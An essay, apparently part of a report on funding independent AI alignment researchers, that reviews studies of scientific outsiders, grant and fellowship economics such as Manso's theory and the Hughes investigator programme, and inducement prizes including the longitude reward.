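Sociologists were already arguing about outsiders by 1983, when Thomas Gieryn and Richard Hirsh published *Marginality and Innovation in Science*. They used the early years of X-ray astronomy to test the claim that scientists at the margins of a field are more likely to innovate. They were sceptical, and thought that earlier writers had used "marginal" for too many different things, such as being young, coming from another discipline or working at an obscure institution.

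The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton replied in 1984 with a two-page note, *Is the Marginality Effect All That Marginal?* Roger Handberg also criticized the paper, and Gieryn and Hirsh answered both. The four-page exchange did not settle the matter. Even supporters of outsiders like to quote the 1983 paper's best-known phrase, that marginal scientists may have "a useful ignorance of prevailing assumptions and theories". Jeppesen and Lakhani use it to explain why outsiders succeed, as do Cattani and colleagues.

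According to *The aging of a science and its exploitation of innovation*, most of the scientists behind the early growth of radio and X-ray astronomy in the 1960s had only recently finished their doctorates, and the chance of moving into either area fell with age. These scientists count as outsiders if youth is enough to qualify, but not if an outsider must lack a doctorate.

The dispute is also hard to settle by studying one small field, because a field has only a few important innovations in its first decade or so, and reclassifying a handful of people can change the result. Later researchers dealt with this by using very large databases of patents and papers, but they had to accept cruder measures of what counts as an innovation.

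### Lone inventors

Singh and Fleming (2010), in *Lone Inventors as Sources of Breakthroughs*, used US patents to ask whether people who invent alone produce more breakthroughs than teams do. Earlier results had conflicted, as MIT Sloan Management Review's *Collaboration Matters* notes. Some of that earlier research had assumed that whatever produces more breakthroughs also produces more failures, and vice versa.

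Singh and Fleming argued that collaboration could reduce the number of very poor inventions, because colleagues catch bad ideas early, and increase the number of very good ones, because colleagues bring more knowledge to combine. In the data, people who invented alone did have fewer breakthroughs and more particularly poor outcomes, especially if they had no affiliation with an organisation. This may be the most discouraging result in the literature for someone deciding whether to fund independent researchers, because it concerns people who had neither a team nor an institution.

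Singh and Fleming used quantile regression, which looks separately at different points in the range of outcomes, from the least successful patents to the most successful. They found that the effect of collaboration was more than an improvement in the average. Part of it came from the variety of technical experience in a team, and part from the number of outside people its members had worked with. Varied experience was relatively better at preventing poor inventions, while outside contacts were relatively better at producing breakthroughs. If these relationships are causal, a funder could give independent researchers some of the benefits of a team by paying for critics and introductions as well as living costs.

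Patents are an imperfect guide to how lone inventors compare with others. Inventors who work alone may be people nobody wanted to work with, or people with less ambitious ideas. If so, a team would help them less than the averages imply. Researchers also usually judge a patent by how often later patents cite it, and the same idea could collect more citations at a large company, where the inventor's colleagues know the invention and may build on it.

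The disadvantage of working alone may also depend on the task. In *Revisiting the Role of Collaboration in Creating Breakthrough Inventions*, Chan, Mihm and Sosa (2021) object that earlier studies ignored whether an invention can be broken into parts, and they find that whether teams beat lone inventors depends on this. A team can give each component of a machine to a specialist if the components are separable, but it gains much less from extra people when every part depends on every other. A large alignment experiment is easy to divide, since one person can build the training data while another writes the evaluation. A new theoretical framework may be much harder to divide, although its author still needs someone to find the mistakes.

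### The pivot penalty

The largest study of people who change topic is *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (2025), which Ryan Hill and colleagues published in *Nature* using data on millions of papers and patents. For each paper, they compared the journals in its reference list with the journals the same researcher had cited before. A paper with the same mix of journals scored zero, and a paper with no overlap scored one. For example, a biologist who suddenly cites only machine learning conferences has made a very large pivot.

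Hill and colleagues found that the further researchers moved from their previous work, the less impact their new work tended to have, and that this penalty had grown over five decades. It appeared in nearly every field and at different career stages. It also appeared among researchers who moved into COVID-19 research in 2020, even though they had an obvious reason to change topic and new work was in great demand.

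This result fits badly with the popular view of outsiders. Works in Progress reports that among work published before 2000, researchers who crossed between distant disciplines were three times as likely to produce something in the top 10% for citations. The two findings may concern different things, because a paper can connect distant fields by having a specialist from each among its authors, without anyone having to pivot. The magazine also counts 18 winners of major computing and neuroscience awards whose citations link AI with brain science, 14 of whom had at least partly interdisciplinary training. That high share is unsurprising in a subject that combines two disciplines, and a list of winners provides little evidence about a newcomer's odds.

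The pivot penalty has limits as evidence too. Some of it may reflect obscurity, since someone who has just entered a field has few friends there to read and cite their papers. The penalty is also measured paper by paper. A physicist's first paper in biology may be weak and the fifth excellent, but the fifth would count as a small pivot because the physicist has already been publishing in biology. Max Delbrück's later phage papers would have counted as small pivots for the same reason. A funder who supports someone changing fields should probably expect a poor first year, and a one-year grant could easily end before the benefits arrive.

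### How outsiders can be worse on average and better at the top

Defenders of outsiders often respond to such results by arguing that science depends on its best work rather than its average work. The argument is reasonable, and a small example shows when it holds.

Suppose we could score every research project. Insiders' scores follow a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, so about two thirds of their projects score between 40 and 60. Outsiders average 45. A project below 30 is a failure, one above 60 is good, and one above 80 is a breakthrough. The table shows what happens if outsiders' scores are more spread out than insiders' (a standard deviation of 15) and if the spread is the same.

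| Result | Insiders | Outsiders with a wider spread | Outsiders with the same spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure (below 30) | 2.3% | 15.9% | 6.7% |
| Good (above 60) | 15.9% | 15.9% | 6.7% |
| Breakthrough (above 80) | 0.13% | 0.98% | 0.02% |

Outsiders with a wider spread of results than insiders fail about seven times as often and have about seven times as many breakthroughs. Outsiders with the same spread as insiders do worse on every measure, and the gap is largest for breakthroughs. Both groups of outsiders have the same average, so a funder can't tell them apart by the average alone.

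Even in the favourable case, a funder would have to support about 100 outsiders to expect one breakthrough, and a funder who made ten grants would have a 91% chance of seeing none. The argument from the upper tail therefore works best for large funders, or for small ones willing to accept that their own grants will probably produce no breakthrough.

The evidence is mixed on which column is closer to the truth. The lone inventors in Singh and Fleming's study resemble the pattern in the last column, with more failures and fewer breakthroughs. Hill and colleagues mainly measured impact by whether a paper reached the top 5% for citations in its field and year. The pivot penalty therefore applies to fairly exceptional work, and people can't dismiss it by saying that only the best papers matter.

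Outsiders could still be more likely than insiders to produce the very best results. Suppose the outsiders with widely spread scores averaged 40 instead of 45. Only 3.9% of them would reach the score that 5% of insiders reach, so a study of the top 5% would find outsiders at a disadvantage. But they would still be almost three times as likely as insiders to score above 80. We don't know whether real outsiders follow a similar pattern, because results this rare are difficult to study and citations are a poor way to compare them.

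The InnoCentive result is also compatible with a low average because a firm there needed only one good solution and could ignore the rest. A bad entry wasted little more than the time it took to read, and more entries gave the firm more chances of finding a good one. The problems that firms considered solved had attracted about 17 submissions on average, compared with seven for the unsolved ones. The solvers had also chosen problems to which they thought their knowledge applied, so Jeppesen and Lakhani's finding does not imply that a firm should assign its chemistry problems to randomly chosen physicists.

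Self-selection may also explain why outsiders' papers did well after a star's death despite the pivot penalty. Scientists have little reason to enter someone else's subfield unless they have an unusually good idea for it. The entrants that Azoulay and colleagues observed could therefore have done well even if most scientists would do badly after the same move. The entrants had also already succeeded in research elsewhere. The study counted papers published in the subfield, so it leaves out any outsiders who tried to enter and never published.

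This makes an applicant's reason for changing fields important to a funder. An engineer who has noticed that a method from control theory solves a particular alignment problem resembles the successful InnoCentive solvers. An engineer who wants to work on alignment because it is important, and hopes to find a problem during the grant, is more like the people who suffer the pivot penalty. The second engineer might still be worth funding, but the studies that favour outsiders give little support for doing so.

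### Few of these outsiders lacked a doctorate

Most of this research is about people who crossed between fields. In the InnoCentive survey, 65% of solvers had a doctorate and another 19% had some other advanced degree. Jeppesen and Lakhani report that their results stayed much the same when they took doctorates into account, so distance from the field still mattered, but they do not say whether people with doctorates won more often.

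*Abstracts 1-199*, Simonton's collection of summaries of his papers, describes a rare study of formal education itself. In 1983 he reanalysed a 1926 study of 301 historical geniuses and found that creators' eminence tended to rise with formal education up to a middling amount and then fall. He also found that American presidents with a middling amount of education were the least dogmatic. He concluded that the best preparation for creative work was a college education that stopped just short of a bachelor's degree.

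This conclusion is much too strong. The sample of 301 included only people who were already famous, which could make schooling look less useful than it was, just as a study of only funded applicants could understate the value of doctorates. The geniuses also lived before scientific careers normally required a research doctorate.

The studies differ in what they mean by an outsider, and only Simonton's is directly about credentials.

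| Study | Who the outsiders were | Type of outsider | Education |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeppesen and Lakhani | Solvers who rated a problem as far from their expertise | Disciplinary | 65% had doctorates |
| Azoulay and colleagues | Scientists new to a dead star's subfield | Disciplinary, often by a short distance | Mostly research faculty, where known |
| Gieryn and Hirsh | X-ray astronomers with various marks of marginality | Several types | Mostly trained scientists |
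| Singh and Fleming | Inventors alone on a patent, with or without an organisation | Institutional, for those without one | Patents do not record it |
| Hill and colleagues | Researchers citing unfamiliar journals | Disciplinary | Enough to have published before |
| Simonton | Famous creators with less formal education | Credential | Varied |

Singh and Fleming's unaffiliated inventors are the closest match to independent alignment researchers, though still a loose one. Many independent researchers have mentors and discuss their drafts online, so they don't work entirely alone. They also live on grants, whereas an unaffiliated inventor usually has to fit the work around a job or pay for it from savings. If lack of time and money explains much of the inventors' poor record, a grant would remove part of the disadvantage. But if the main cause is a lack of colleagues to talk them out of bad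 ideas, a grant that lets someone work alone for longer could just produce more poor work.

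## Economic studies of grants and fellowships

The terms of a grant influence how researchers use the time it gives them. Someone who must show results within a year has good reason to pick a project that will almost certainly produce some. Economists have studied which terms encourage researchers to try less certain ideas, and how much grants add to what applicants would have done anyway.

### Why an early failure should not end the funding

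Much of this research builds on the theory in *Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011). An example with invented numbers illustrates the main idea. Suppose a researcher has funding for two periods and cares only about the total value of their work. A safe project produces work worth 1 in each period. A risky project has a 0.3 chance of being worth 3 per period and is otherwise worth nothing. The researcher can find out which by trying it for one period.

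The risky project is worth 0.9 on average in the first period (0.3 × 3), slightly less than the safe project's 1. But the researcher can use the result in the second period. If the risky project works, they continue with it and get another 3. If it fails, they return to the safe project and get 1. The second period is therefore worth 1.6 on average (0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 1), so trying the risky project first yields 2.5 in total (0.9 + 1.6), compared with 2 for choosing the safe project in both periods.

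Now suppose the funder stops paying after a first failure. The researcher can no longer return to the safe project, so exploring yields only 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8. That is less than 2, so the researcher chooses the safe project.

Longer funding makes exploration more attractive only if the funder tolerates failure. Suppose the risky project has a chance q of working and the funding lasts n periods. Exploring yields 3qn + (1 − q)(n − 1) if the researcher can return to the safe project after a failure, and 3qn if a failure ends the funding. The safe project yields n. The table gives the chance of success above which exploring yields more.

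| Length of funding | Funding continues after a failure | Funding ends at the first failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 period | 33% | 33% |
| 2 periods | 20% | 33% |
| 5 periods | 9% | 33% |

It makes sense for a researcher with five periods of patient funding to try an idea that has a one in ten chance of working. If the funder is impatient, trying that idea never makes sense, however long the grant, because a longer grant also gives the researcher more to lose.

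Manso's own model is harder to solve because the researcher can also do nothing, and the funder sees only success or failure. A funder who only tolerated failure might pay for idleness, so the best contract for encouraging exploration in this model tolerates early failure and rewards later success. It pays no bonus for early success, because the safe method is more likely to produce it. Someone who fails and then succeeds earns more than someone who succeeds and then fails. For the riskiest projects, even someone who fails twice may earn more than someone with one early success, because two failures can be better evidence that the person tried something new.

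It can still make sense for funders to stop paying, because the threat of losing money discourages idleness as well as exploration, and Manso finds that either effect can be larger. His result about commitment is clearer. A funder may prefer to stop after a failure, so the researcher needs a promise in advance. A series of short contracts is as good as one long contract for getting people to do safe work, but it is always a more expensive way to get them to explore, and sometimes it can't do so at all. A one-year grant with a possible renewal is the start of such a series.

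Ederer and Manso (2011), in *Is Pay-for-Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, tested the theory in a laboratory. Subjects whose contracts tolerated early failure and rewarded later success explored more than subjects on a fixed wage or ordinary performance pay, and were more likely to discover a new business strategy. They also report, in the published version, that the threat of termination can reduce innovation and that generous severance pay can partly offset this effect.

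The comparison with a fixed wage is useful because an ordinary grant is similar to one. Tolerance of failure worked better when subjects could also expect a reward for eventual success, which for a researcher might be a longer grant or a job. But research funders, unlike people running a laboratory game, don't know whether there is a better strategy to find.

### Howard Hughes investigators and similar scientists

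Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Manso tested the theory on working scientists in *Incentives and Creativity* (2009, revised and published in 2011). The paper begins with the geneticist Mario Capecchi, who asked NIH in 1980 to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two of them but thought the third, an attempt to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells, had almost no chance of working. NIH gave him the grant and advised him to drop the third project. He put nearly all his effort into that project and succeeded. When he applied for renewal in 1984, the reviewers wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." The work won him a share of a Nobel Prize in 2007.

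Capecchi took the risk even though he thought failure would have ended his NIH funding. To study what scientists do when the incentives favour risk, Azoulay and colleagues compared NIH's standard research grant, the R01, with the investigator programme of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American nonprofit. An R01 pays for a specific project, and its renewal depends heavily on results. Hughes appoints a person, usually for five years at first, and lets them change direction. Hughes reviewers give detailed feedback, and anyone who loses the appointment gets two more years of funding while they look for other support.

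The first Hughes review was lenient in practice. About 15% of investigators lost their appointments, and how much they had published did not clearly affect their chances of keeping them. At the second review, 28% of those remaining lost their appointments, and publications mattered a lot. This pattern is close to what Manso's theory recommends.

Hughes picks scientists who are already excellent, so comparing them with ordinary NIH grantees would mostly reflect how well Hughes selects. Azoulay and colleagues instead compared 73 Hughes scientists appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes who worked in the same fields and still needed NIH grants. Even these prize winners had weaker records at the start, averaging 3.7 papers in the top 1% for citations, compared with 8.5 for the Hughes group.

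To make the groups more alike, the economists estimated each scientist's probability of a Hughes appointment from characteristics such as publications, NIH funding, sex, degree and type of laboratory. They used propensity-score weighting, which gives more weight to the prize winners who most resembled Hughes investigators. A prize winner with probability p gets a weight proportional to p ÷ (1 − p), so one with a 50% chance of appointment counts nine times as much as one with a 10% chance. They dropped four Hughes investigators whose records were too good to match and 45 prize winners who had very little chance of appointment. They compared how each group's output changed after the appointment date, as in the study of star scientists' deaths.

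By this method, a Hughes appointment increased a scientist's publications by 39%, papers in the top 5% for citations by 55%, and papers in the top 1% by 97%. The two groups performed about equally for three years after the appointment, and the Hughes investigators pulled ahead only after four or five years.

Hughes investigators also published 35% more "flops", papers that ranked lower for citations than anything they had published before the appointment. Azoulay and colleagues take this as a sign that the investigators were taking more risks, and as evidence that Hughes didn't merely pick people who were about to do well. I think this is weaker evidence than it looks, because anyone who publishes more papers will have more flops.

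Estimated with comparable methods, the investigators' total output rose by about 26% and their flops by 31% to 37%, so flops made up only a slightly larger share of their papers.

The evidence on novelty is consistent with the evidence on risk, but the effects are modest. After their appointments, Hughes investigators reused about 10% fewer of their old subject keywords than the prize winners did, and a wider range of journals cited their work. Their keywords were also about 3% newer, a difference of roughly seven months given that the average keyword was about 23 years old.

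### Is the Hughes effect too good to be true?

The science blog Nintil says it may be, mainly because Hughes knew more about the candidates than the economists did. Hughes panels studied each finalist's record and plans in depth, while Azoulay and colleagues had only statistics, which explained about 16% of the variation in who got an appointment.

Nintil compares this to choosing fund managers by their past returns. Some managers with excellent records are skilled and others have been lucky, and their records look the same until the lucky managers' returns fall. If Hughes could recognise skill, while the weighting favoured prize winners who had been lucky, Hughes appointees would outperform the prize winners after the appointments even if the money had no effect. The prize winners did produce fewer top papers after that date, which fits this explanation.

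Nintil points out that a simpler before-and-after comparison, without the weighting, puts the increase in top papers at 43% instead of 97%. Azoulay and colleagues have a good reason to prefer the larger number, because Hughes tended to appoint people who had just had a few unusually productive years. A simple comparison therefore starts from a temporary high and understates any later gain. But the larger number's standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 23% to 215%, and that range doesn't account for the possibility that Hughes chose better people in ways the data missed.

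Azoulay and colleagues, like Nintil, doubt whether the model would scale. Hughes considers only exceptionally promising scientists, and eminent reviewers spend a lot of time giving them feedback. A programme ten times the size would have to accept weaker candidates and probably give them worse advice. The Hughes investigators also had larger budgets, and published no more papers per dollar than scientists on NIH grants.

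NIH has a similar programme, the Director's Pioneer Award, which gives selected scientists five years of flexible money. Nintil describes an evaluation of 35 winners from 2004 to 2006. Expert reviewers rated the winners' work above that of finalists and of similar scientists with R01s. But sets of ordinary grants that cost the same as the awards usually produced more citations in total. This matters less if a funder mainly wants a few exceptional papers, but the evaluation had no per-dollar figures for those.

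An earlier evaluation of the award asked unsuccessful applicants what they had done next. About 80% had pursued their proposed research at least partly, and 24% had pursued all of it, using other grants or no funding. The applicants were established scientists with laboratories, and an independent researcher would have fewer ways to continue, although Byrnes did alignment research in his spare time before he had a grant.

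Nintil also discusses a model by Vilkkumaa and colleagues (2015) that seems to contradict Manso's advice. In their model, a funder who wants breakthroughs should start many projects and quickly stop the unpromising ones. That makes sense if the funder is only choosing among existing projects. But Nintil objects that researchers decide what to propose partly by guessing what a funder will tolerate. If they expect an early cut-off, they may never propose slow and uncertain projects.

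### Applicants just above and below the line

Azoulay and colleagues had no data on the scientists whom Hughes narrowly rejected. NIH keeps records of its rejected applicants, so researchers can compare people who just missed funding with people who just received it, a method called regression discontinuity. If a funder ranks 100 applications and funds the top 20, applicants 20 and 21 are probably almost equally good. If people just above the line later do better than people just below it, the grant is the likely reason.

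Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity*, studied applications for R01 grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) between 1980 and 2000. NIH did not follow its ranking of applications exactly, so they used each applicant's position relative to the funding cutoff to predict the chance of getting a grant, then estimated the grant's effect from differences in that predicted chance. A grant worth about $1.7 million led to only one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of 7%, which implies that applicants would have published about 14 papers without it.

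Jacob and Lefgren think that scientists who miss an NIH grant often find money elsewhere, so this result does not mean that $1.7 million of research produces one paper. Suppose a grant adds five papers compared with having no money, but 80% of the narrowly rejected applicants get an equally good grant from someone else. The applicants NIH funded would then average only one more paper than those it narrowly rejected (5 × 0.2). The research is productive in this example, but NIH's decision makes little difference to whether it happens. In alignment, Byrnes similarly found another funder after the LTFF turned him down.

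In *The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity*, Jacob and Lefgren (2011) used the same approach to study fellowships for recent PhD graduates. A fellowship also led to about one additional publication over five years, but that was a 20% increase because these researchers published much less. *Postdoctoral Fellowships and Career Choice in Science* (NBER, 2018) summarises research by Misty Heggeness and colleagues, who found that NIH's fellowship programme increased the number of postdoctoral researchers who later won an NIH grant. Winning a grant is a useful sign of a research career, although fellows may also have learned how to write successful NIH applications.

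Regression discontinuity is less reliable here because NIH staff have some freedom to choose applicants out of order. If they pick the most promising people from below the line, those who get money there are no longer comparable with those who don't. *Administrative Discretion in Scientific Funding*, a study of the same fellowship programme, warns that the method does not suit many science-funding schemes for this reason. The study also found that peer reviewers' rankings predicted later success better than the staff's choices did, which is a reason to doubt that funders can spot talent by instinct.

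Smaller programmes in other countries give little reason to expect large effects. *The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* (2014) compared young Russian medical researchers who won a presidential grant with those who applied and lost. The winners' publications and citations grew no faster than the losers'. Combining these results with studies from the United States, Germany, Norway and Denmark gave a small positive effect, which the paper attributes to productive young scientists becoming more productive as they matured, with or without a grant.

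These studies all measure benefits to the recipient's own career, so they can miss effects on the rest of the field. Azoulay, Graff Zivin, Li and Sampat studied whole research areas, using quirks in NIH's rules that gave some areas more money than others of similar quality. An extra $10 million of NIH funding led to a net increase of 2.7 patents by drug and biotechnology companies. That figure includes the effects of other people using the research, and a rejected scientist who finds money elsewhere does not cancel it out. This kind of total matters to a large donor to alignment, because new money can do more than change who gets funded.

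### Small firms that choose their own topics

Grants to small companies have sometimes had much larger effects. Sabrina Howell's *Financing Innovation* (2017) compared firms ranked just above and just below the cut-off for funding in the US Department of Energy's part of the Small Business Innovation Research programme, which gives firms a small first grant to test an idea and then lets them apply for a larger one. A first grant of about $150,000 increased a firm's chance of later raising venture capital from 10% to 19%, and also increased its patents and revenue. The second grant, of about $1 million, had much smaller effects.

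The first grant helped most when a firm had trouble raising money, which fits Jacob and Lefgren's explanation for the small effect of NIH grants. Howell also found that the grants probably worked by paying for prototypes rather than by signalling a firm's quality to investors. This is encouraging for a donor who wants to give newcomers small sums to test ideas. But a start-up with a working prototype can go to investors, while someone with a promising alignment result usually has to find another donor or an employer.

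The Air Force runs its own part of the same programme, and for years it asked firms to work on very specific topics, such as a replacement for the silver paint on advanced aircraft. After 2018 it added "Open" competitions, in which a firm could propose any technology it thought the Air Force might need. *Opening Up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches. Both used the same review process, in which three evaluators scored each proposal, so the economists could again compare firms near the cut-off. They focused on 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won before.

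Winning an Open award increased a firm's chance of getting a later military contract outside the programme by 11.4 percentage points, of venture capital investment by 12 points, and of a patent by 8.9 points. Winning a conventional award had no positive effect on any of these outcomes. It made the firm more likely to win another award from the same programme, which is a poor result because the programme is meant to help firms move beyond it.

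Some of the benefit of open competitions seems to come from letting applicants choose what to work on. Open competitions also attracted younger firms with fewer military connections, which might have been better applicants. But the advantage remained when Howell and colleagues accounted for the firms' age, size and technology, and it appeared even among firms that had previously applied to conventional competitions. Conventional awards also led to more patenting when their topics were less specific.

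They attribute this to firms knowing about useful technologies that the Air Force had not thought to ask for. An alignment researcher could likewise have noticed a problem that no funder has listed. But the firms were often adapting products they were already developing for private customers, and a successful firm could hope for a large military contract. An independent researcher has no similar customer. Freedom to choose a topic is also most useful to someone who already has a good idea for one, as the InnoCentive solvers did.

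### When more money only raises pay

The comparisons so far assume that extra money pays for extra research. Austan Goolsbee's *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998) shows how this assumption can fail. Most research spending goes on salaries, and training a scientist takes years, so when a government suddenly spends more, employers compete for scientists who are already trained.

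Suppose a field has 100 researchers who each earn $100,000, and donors raise total funding from $10 million to $11 million. If ten equally good people join at the same salary, the field gets 10% more research. If nobody can join, each researcher earns $110,000 and the field gets almost no extra research. The result is usually somewhere between these two cases.

Goolsbee found that US government research spending significantly raised scientists' pay, especially in defence-related occupations such as physics and aeronautical engineering. He estimated that studies that leave out this effect could overstate the benefits of research funding by 30% to 50%. Companies that received no government money also had to pay more for scientists, so some probably did less research.

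The same thing could happen in alignment if donors and labs compete for the few people who can lead a research team. Outbidding another employer mostly moves a researcher who is already in the field, which is an argument for grants that bring in capable newcomers. Alignment can also recruit from the much larger fields of software engineering and mathematics, so its supply of junior researchers may grow faster than the supply of aeronautical engineers did. Experienced mentors are harder to add quickly, and if every new fellowship needs them, much of the new money could go into their salaries.

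Higher pay can persuade researchers to stay and, over several years, attract students into the field. Spending on computing also avoids the problem of scarce researchers. Still, the amount of research may not grow in proportion to a donor's budget.

### What carries over to independent researchers

Nearly all the recipients in these studies had research credentials or ran firms. Every Hughes investigator had a doctorate, a medical degree or both, and held a tenured or tenure-track post. The NIH fellows had recently finished doctorates. A donor therefore can't use these studies to estimate how much a self-taught researcher would do with a year's funding, or use the cost of a biomedical laboratory to estimate the cost of supporting someone who proves theorems at home.

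The reasoning about length, freedom and renewal transfers better because it doesn't depend on the recipient's degree. It may even apply more strongly to independent researchers. A scientist who lost a Hughes appointment still had a university post and two years of money to wind down the work, while an independent researcher whose grant ends may have no income. In the two-period example, a parting payment that the researcher values at 0.29 would make exploring worthwhile again (1.8 + 0.7 × 0.29 = 2.0). That is less than a third of what the safe project yields in one period, so a few months of guaranteed pay after a failed project could be a cheap way to encourage risk-taking.

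Hughes could be lenient because its investigators had already shown that they could do excellent research. When a newcomer has nothing to show after a year, however, the funder may not know whether a good idea failed or the person did little work. In Manso's model, the threat of ending a grant can be useful when idleness is the main danger. A sensible compromise is to start with a short grant and offer a longer one to people who use it well. The first renewal should depend on whether the person made a serious attempt, even if it failed. Funders can judge this by reading the person's notes, code and failed proofs.

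Regular feedback would help with this, though it takes more of a grantmaker's time than reading a final report. Letting researchers change direction takes almost no time by comparison. Seven of the 21 Pioneer winners whom evaluators interviewed had changed what they planned to study, and a grant that held them to their original proposals would have made that harder.

Long commitments are harder for alignment funders than for Hughes, which has its own endowment. After the LTFF's closure, a researcher has little reason to rely on three years' support from a fund that may not last that long. A donor can make the promise believable by setting aside all three years' money at the start.

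## Evidence on prizes, in science and in alignment

A grantmaker has to judge a person or a plan before there are any results, but prize judges can look at the result and ignore the CV, as the firms on InnoCentive did. So prizes ought to suit outsiders. A donor who offers an inducement prize promises money to whoever solves a stated problem, and pays nothing if nobody does. A recognition prize rewards work someone has already done.

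### Who can afford to enter

The entrants carry the risk instead. If ten equally good people compete for a $100,000 prize, each can expect $10,000 on average. Someone who needs $25,000 to live on during the work would lose $15,000 on average, with a 90% chance of losing the full $25,000, so they can't enter without savings or a salary. A professor or lab employee whose salary covers the rent gives up only some evenings. People without an impressive CV often lack a research salary too, so an open contest can exclude many of the people its donor hoped to reach.

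Raising the prize to $250,000 would let the entrants break even on average, but nine of the ten would still lose $25,000. With the original $100,000, the donor could have paid four of them $25,000 each in advance, but would have had to choose the four, a problem that a prize avoids.

In real contests, entrants sometimes spend far more than the prize is worth. *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2011) reports that 26 teams spent over $100 million competing for a $10 million prize for private suborbital spaceflight. The sponsor got an excellent deal, but such prizes only work if the competitors have backers. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, backed the winning team.

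### Harrison and the longitude reward

In 1714 the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a way to find a ship's longitude (its east–west position) at sea. Seven years earlier, a fleet had struck rocks off the Isles of Scilly, and about 2,000 men had died. To win the full reward, a method had to be accurate to within half a degree on a voyage to the West Indies. The Act also required the method to be "practicable and useful at sea", but, as Cattani and colleagues point out, it did not say whether one successful voyage would be enough to prove this.

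One method was to carry a very accurate clock. The Earth turns 15 degrees an hour, so a navigator who knows the time at home can compare it with local time and work out the longitude. Half a degree corresponds to two minutes, so on a 47-day voyage the clock could gain or lose only about two and a half seconds a day.

Even with a public reward on offer, John Harrison relied on insiders to get a hearing. He was a carpenter from Lincolnshire with no formal education, who finished his first clock at 20 and took his plans for a sea clock to London in 1730. The Astronomer Royal, Edmond Halley, sent him to George Graham, one of the best watchmakers in England, who lent him money to build the clock. When it was finished, Graham, Halley and three other fellows of the Royal Society signed a certificate supporting it.

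Harrison's clock went to Lisbon and back in 1736. On the way home, he corrected the crew's estimate of the ship's position by more than 60 miles. The outward journey may have gone much worse. History Today's *Longitude* describes documents suggesting that the clock reached Lisbon with an error far too large to win the reward.

Parliament had set up a committee, later known as the Board of Longitude, to judge proposals. It first met in June 1737, 23 years after the Act, to consider Harrison's clock. He asked for money to build a better one, and the Board granted him £500, half of it in advance. In 1746 he told the Board that his work on the clocks left him unable to support himself and his family. By June 1762 it had paid him £4,000 in ten instalments, at a time when the Astronomer Royal earned £100 a year. His third clock alone took about 19 years, and he finally asked the Board to test instead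 a fourth timekeeper that looked like a large pocket watch.

Harrison's son William took the watch to Jamaica in 1761. It performed well, but the Board ruled the trial insufficient and wanted another. On a voyage to Barbados in 1764, the watch was wrong by only 39 seconds, or about ten miles, which was three times as accurate as the top reward required. The Board agreed unanimously that the watch was accurate enough, but it would not pay in full until Harrison had explained how the watch worked and someone had made successful copies. Parliament wrote these conditions into a new Act in 1765.

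Harrison felt cheated, and he had a case, because the original Act did not require copies. But the Board had good reasons for caution. *The historian and the longitude* (Oxford University Press, 2017) explains that the watch would have been of little use to a navy if it had kept time by luck, or if only Harrison could make one.

The Board's impartiality was another problem. Nevil Maskelyne, who joined it as Astronomer Royal in 1765, had promoted a rival method that used the position of the moon. He reported against the watch, partly because he counted its steady daily gain or loss as an error, although a navigator who knew the rate could correct for it. Works in Progress' *Why innovation prizes fail* (2022) argues in his defense that he wanted more data and knew from experience that the lunar method was cheap and reliable.

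Harrison took the watch apart in front of a committee in August 1765, and the Board then raised his total reward to £10,000. The watchmaker Larcum Kendall made a copy, which James Cook carried on his second Pacific voyage and praised highly. Harrison, still short of the full reward, appealed to George III, who tested another of his watches and took his side. Parliament paid him a further £8,750 in 1773, when he was 80. He received £23,065 in total.

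Works in Progress concludes that the Board of Longitude did its best work as a grantmaker, and that the £20,000 reward had little effect. The Board rejected over a hundred poor proposals before its first meeting. Tobias Mayer, whose tables made the lunar method practical, did not send his results to Britain until 41 years after the Longitude Act. Burton and Nicholas (2017) give the prize more credit in *Prizes, patents and the search for longitude*, where they argue that it attracted key inventors and that the staged payments let them invest in research.

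Both views are plausible in Harrison's case. He was building clocks before he heard of the reward, but the reward gave him a reason to build them for ships. The early payments were about a sixth of what he eventually received, yet they supported him through 25 years of work. A prize with no early payments would have left him needing money to do the work, like the entrant who needs $25,000.

Historians also disagree about how much of the problem Harrison solved. Oxford University Press points out that his watch never went into regular production, and that John Arnold and Thomas Earnshaw later sold chronometers of a quite different design in quantity. But Cattani and colleagues describe his watch as the model for later chronometers. If later makers did not build on its design, the Board was right to ask for more than one successful voyage.

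### Medals and money at the farm shows

Brunt and colleagues studied the prizes offered at the annual shows of the Royal Agricultural Society of England from 1839 to 1939. Inventors entered 15,032 machines and implements and won 1,986 awards. The society announced its prizes a year in advance, tested the entries (often on working farms), and withheld prizes when no machine was good enough. Brunt and colleagues sorted the inventions into 12 types of technology and checked whether each type attracted more entries and patents when the society offered more prizes for it.

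This comparison would be misleading if the society had offered prizes for whatever inventors were already working on. The results from 1856 to 1872 are more reliable because the society rotated its prizes among three groups of machinery on a fixed schedule during those years. Doubling the prize money for a type of technology increased patents by less than 1%, while an extra medal of any kind increased them by 8% and an extra gold medal by 12% to 16%. For patents that inventors valued enough to renew for £50, the increases were 18% for an extra medal and 23% for a gold medal, although these two estimates weakened when Brunt and colleagues accounted for cash prizes.

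Over the whole century, doubling the number of cash prizes increased entries by 23%, but raising their average value slightly reduced entries. The average cash prize was about a third of the price of one machine, and winners could make much more by advertising the society's approval to farmers.

There are good reasons not to rely heavily on these numbers. Outside the rotation years, Brunt and colleagues found no clear effect on patents, and the prize schedules included only 16 gold medals in the whole century. Some inventors may also have switched from one kind of farm machinery to another. In the 2011 version, Brunt and colleagues concluded that switching could not explain the extra patents, but in the published version (2012) they accept that it explains part of the increase.

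The medals also helped people who already had a product to sell. An unknown alignment researcher has no customers but may want a job or a grant, and a respected prize could help with either, much as the Thiel Fellowship helped Olah. A medal from an organisation nobody has heard of would not help, so prestige is hard for a new donor to provide, however much money they have.

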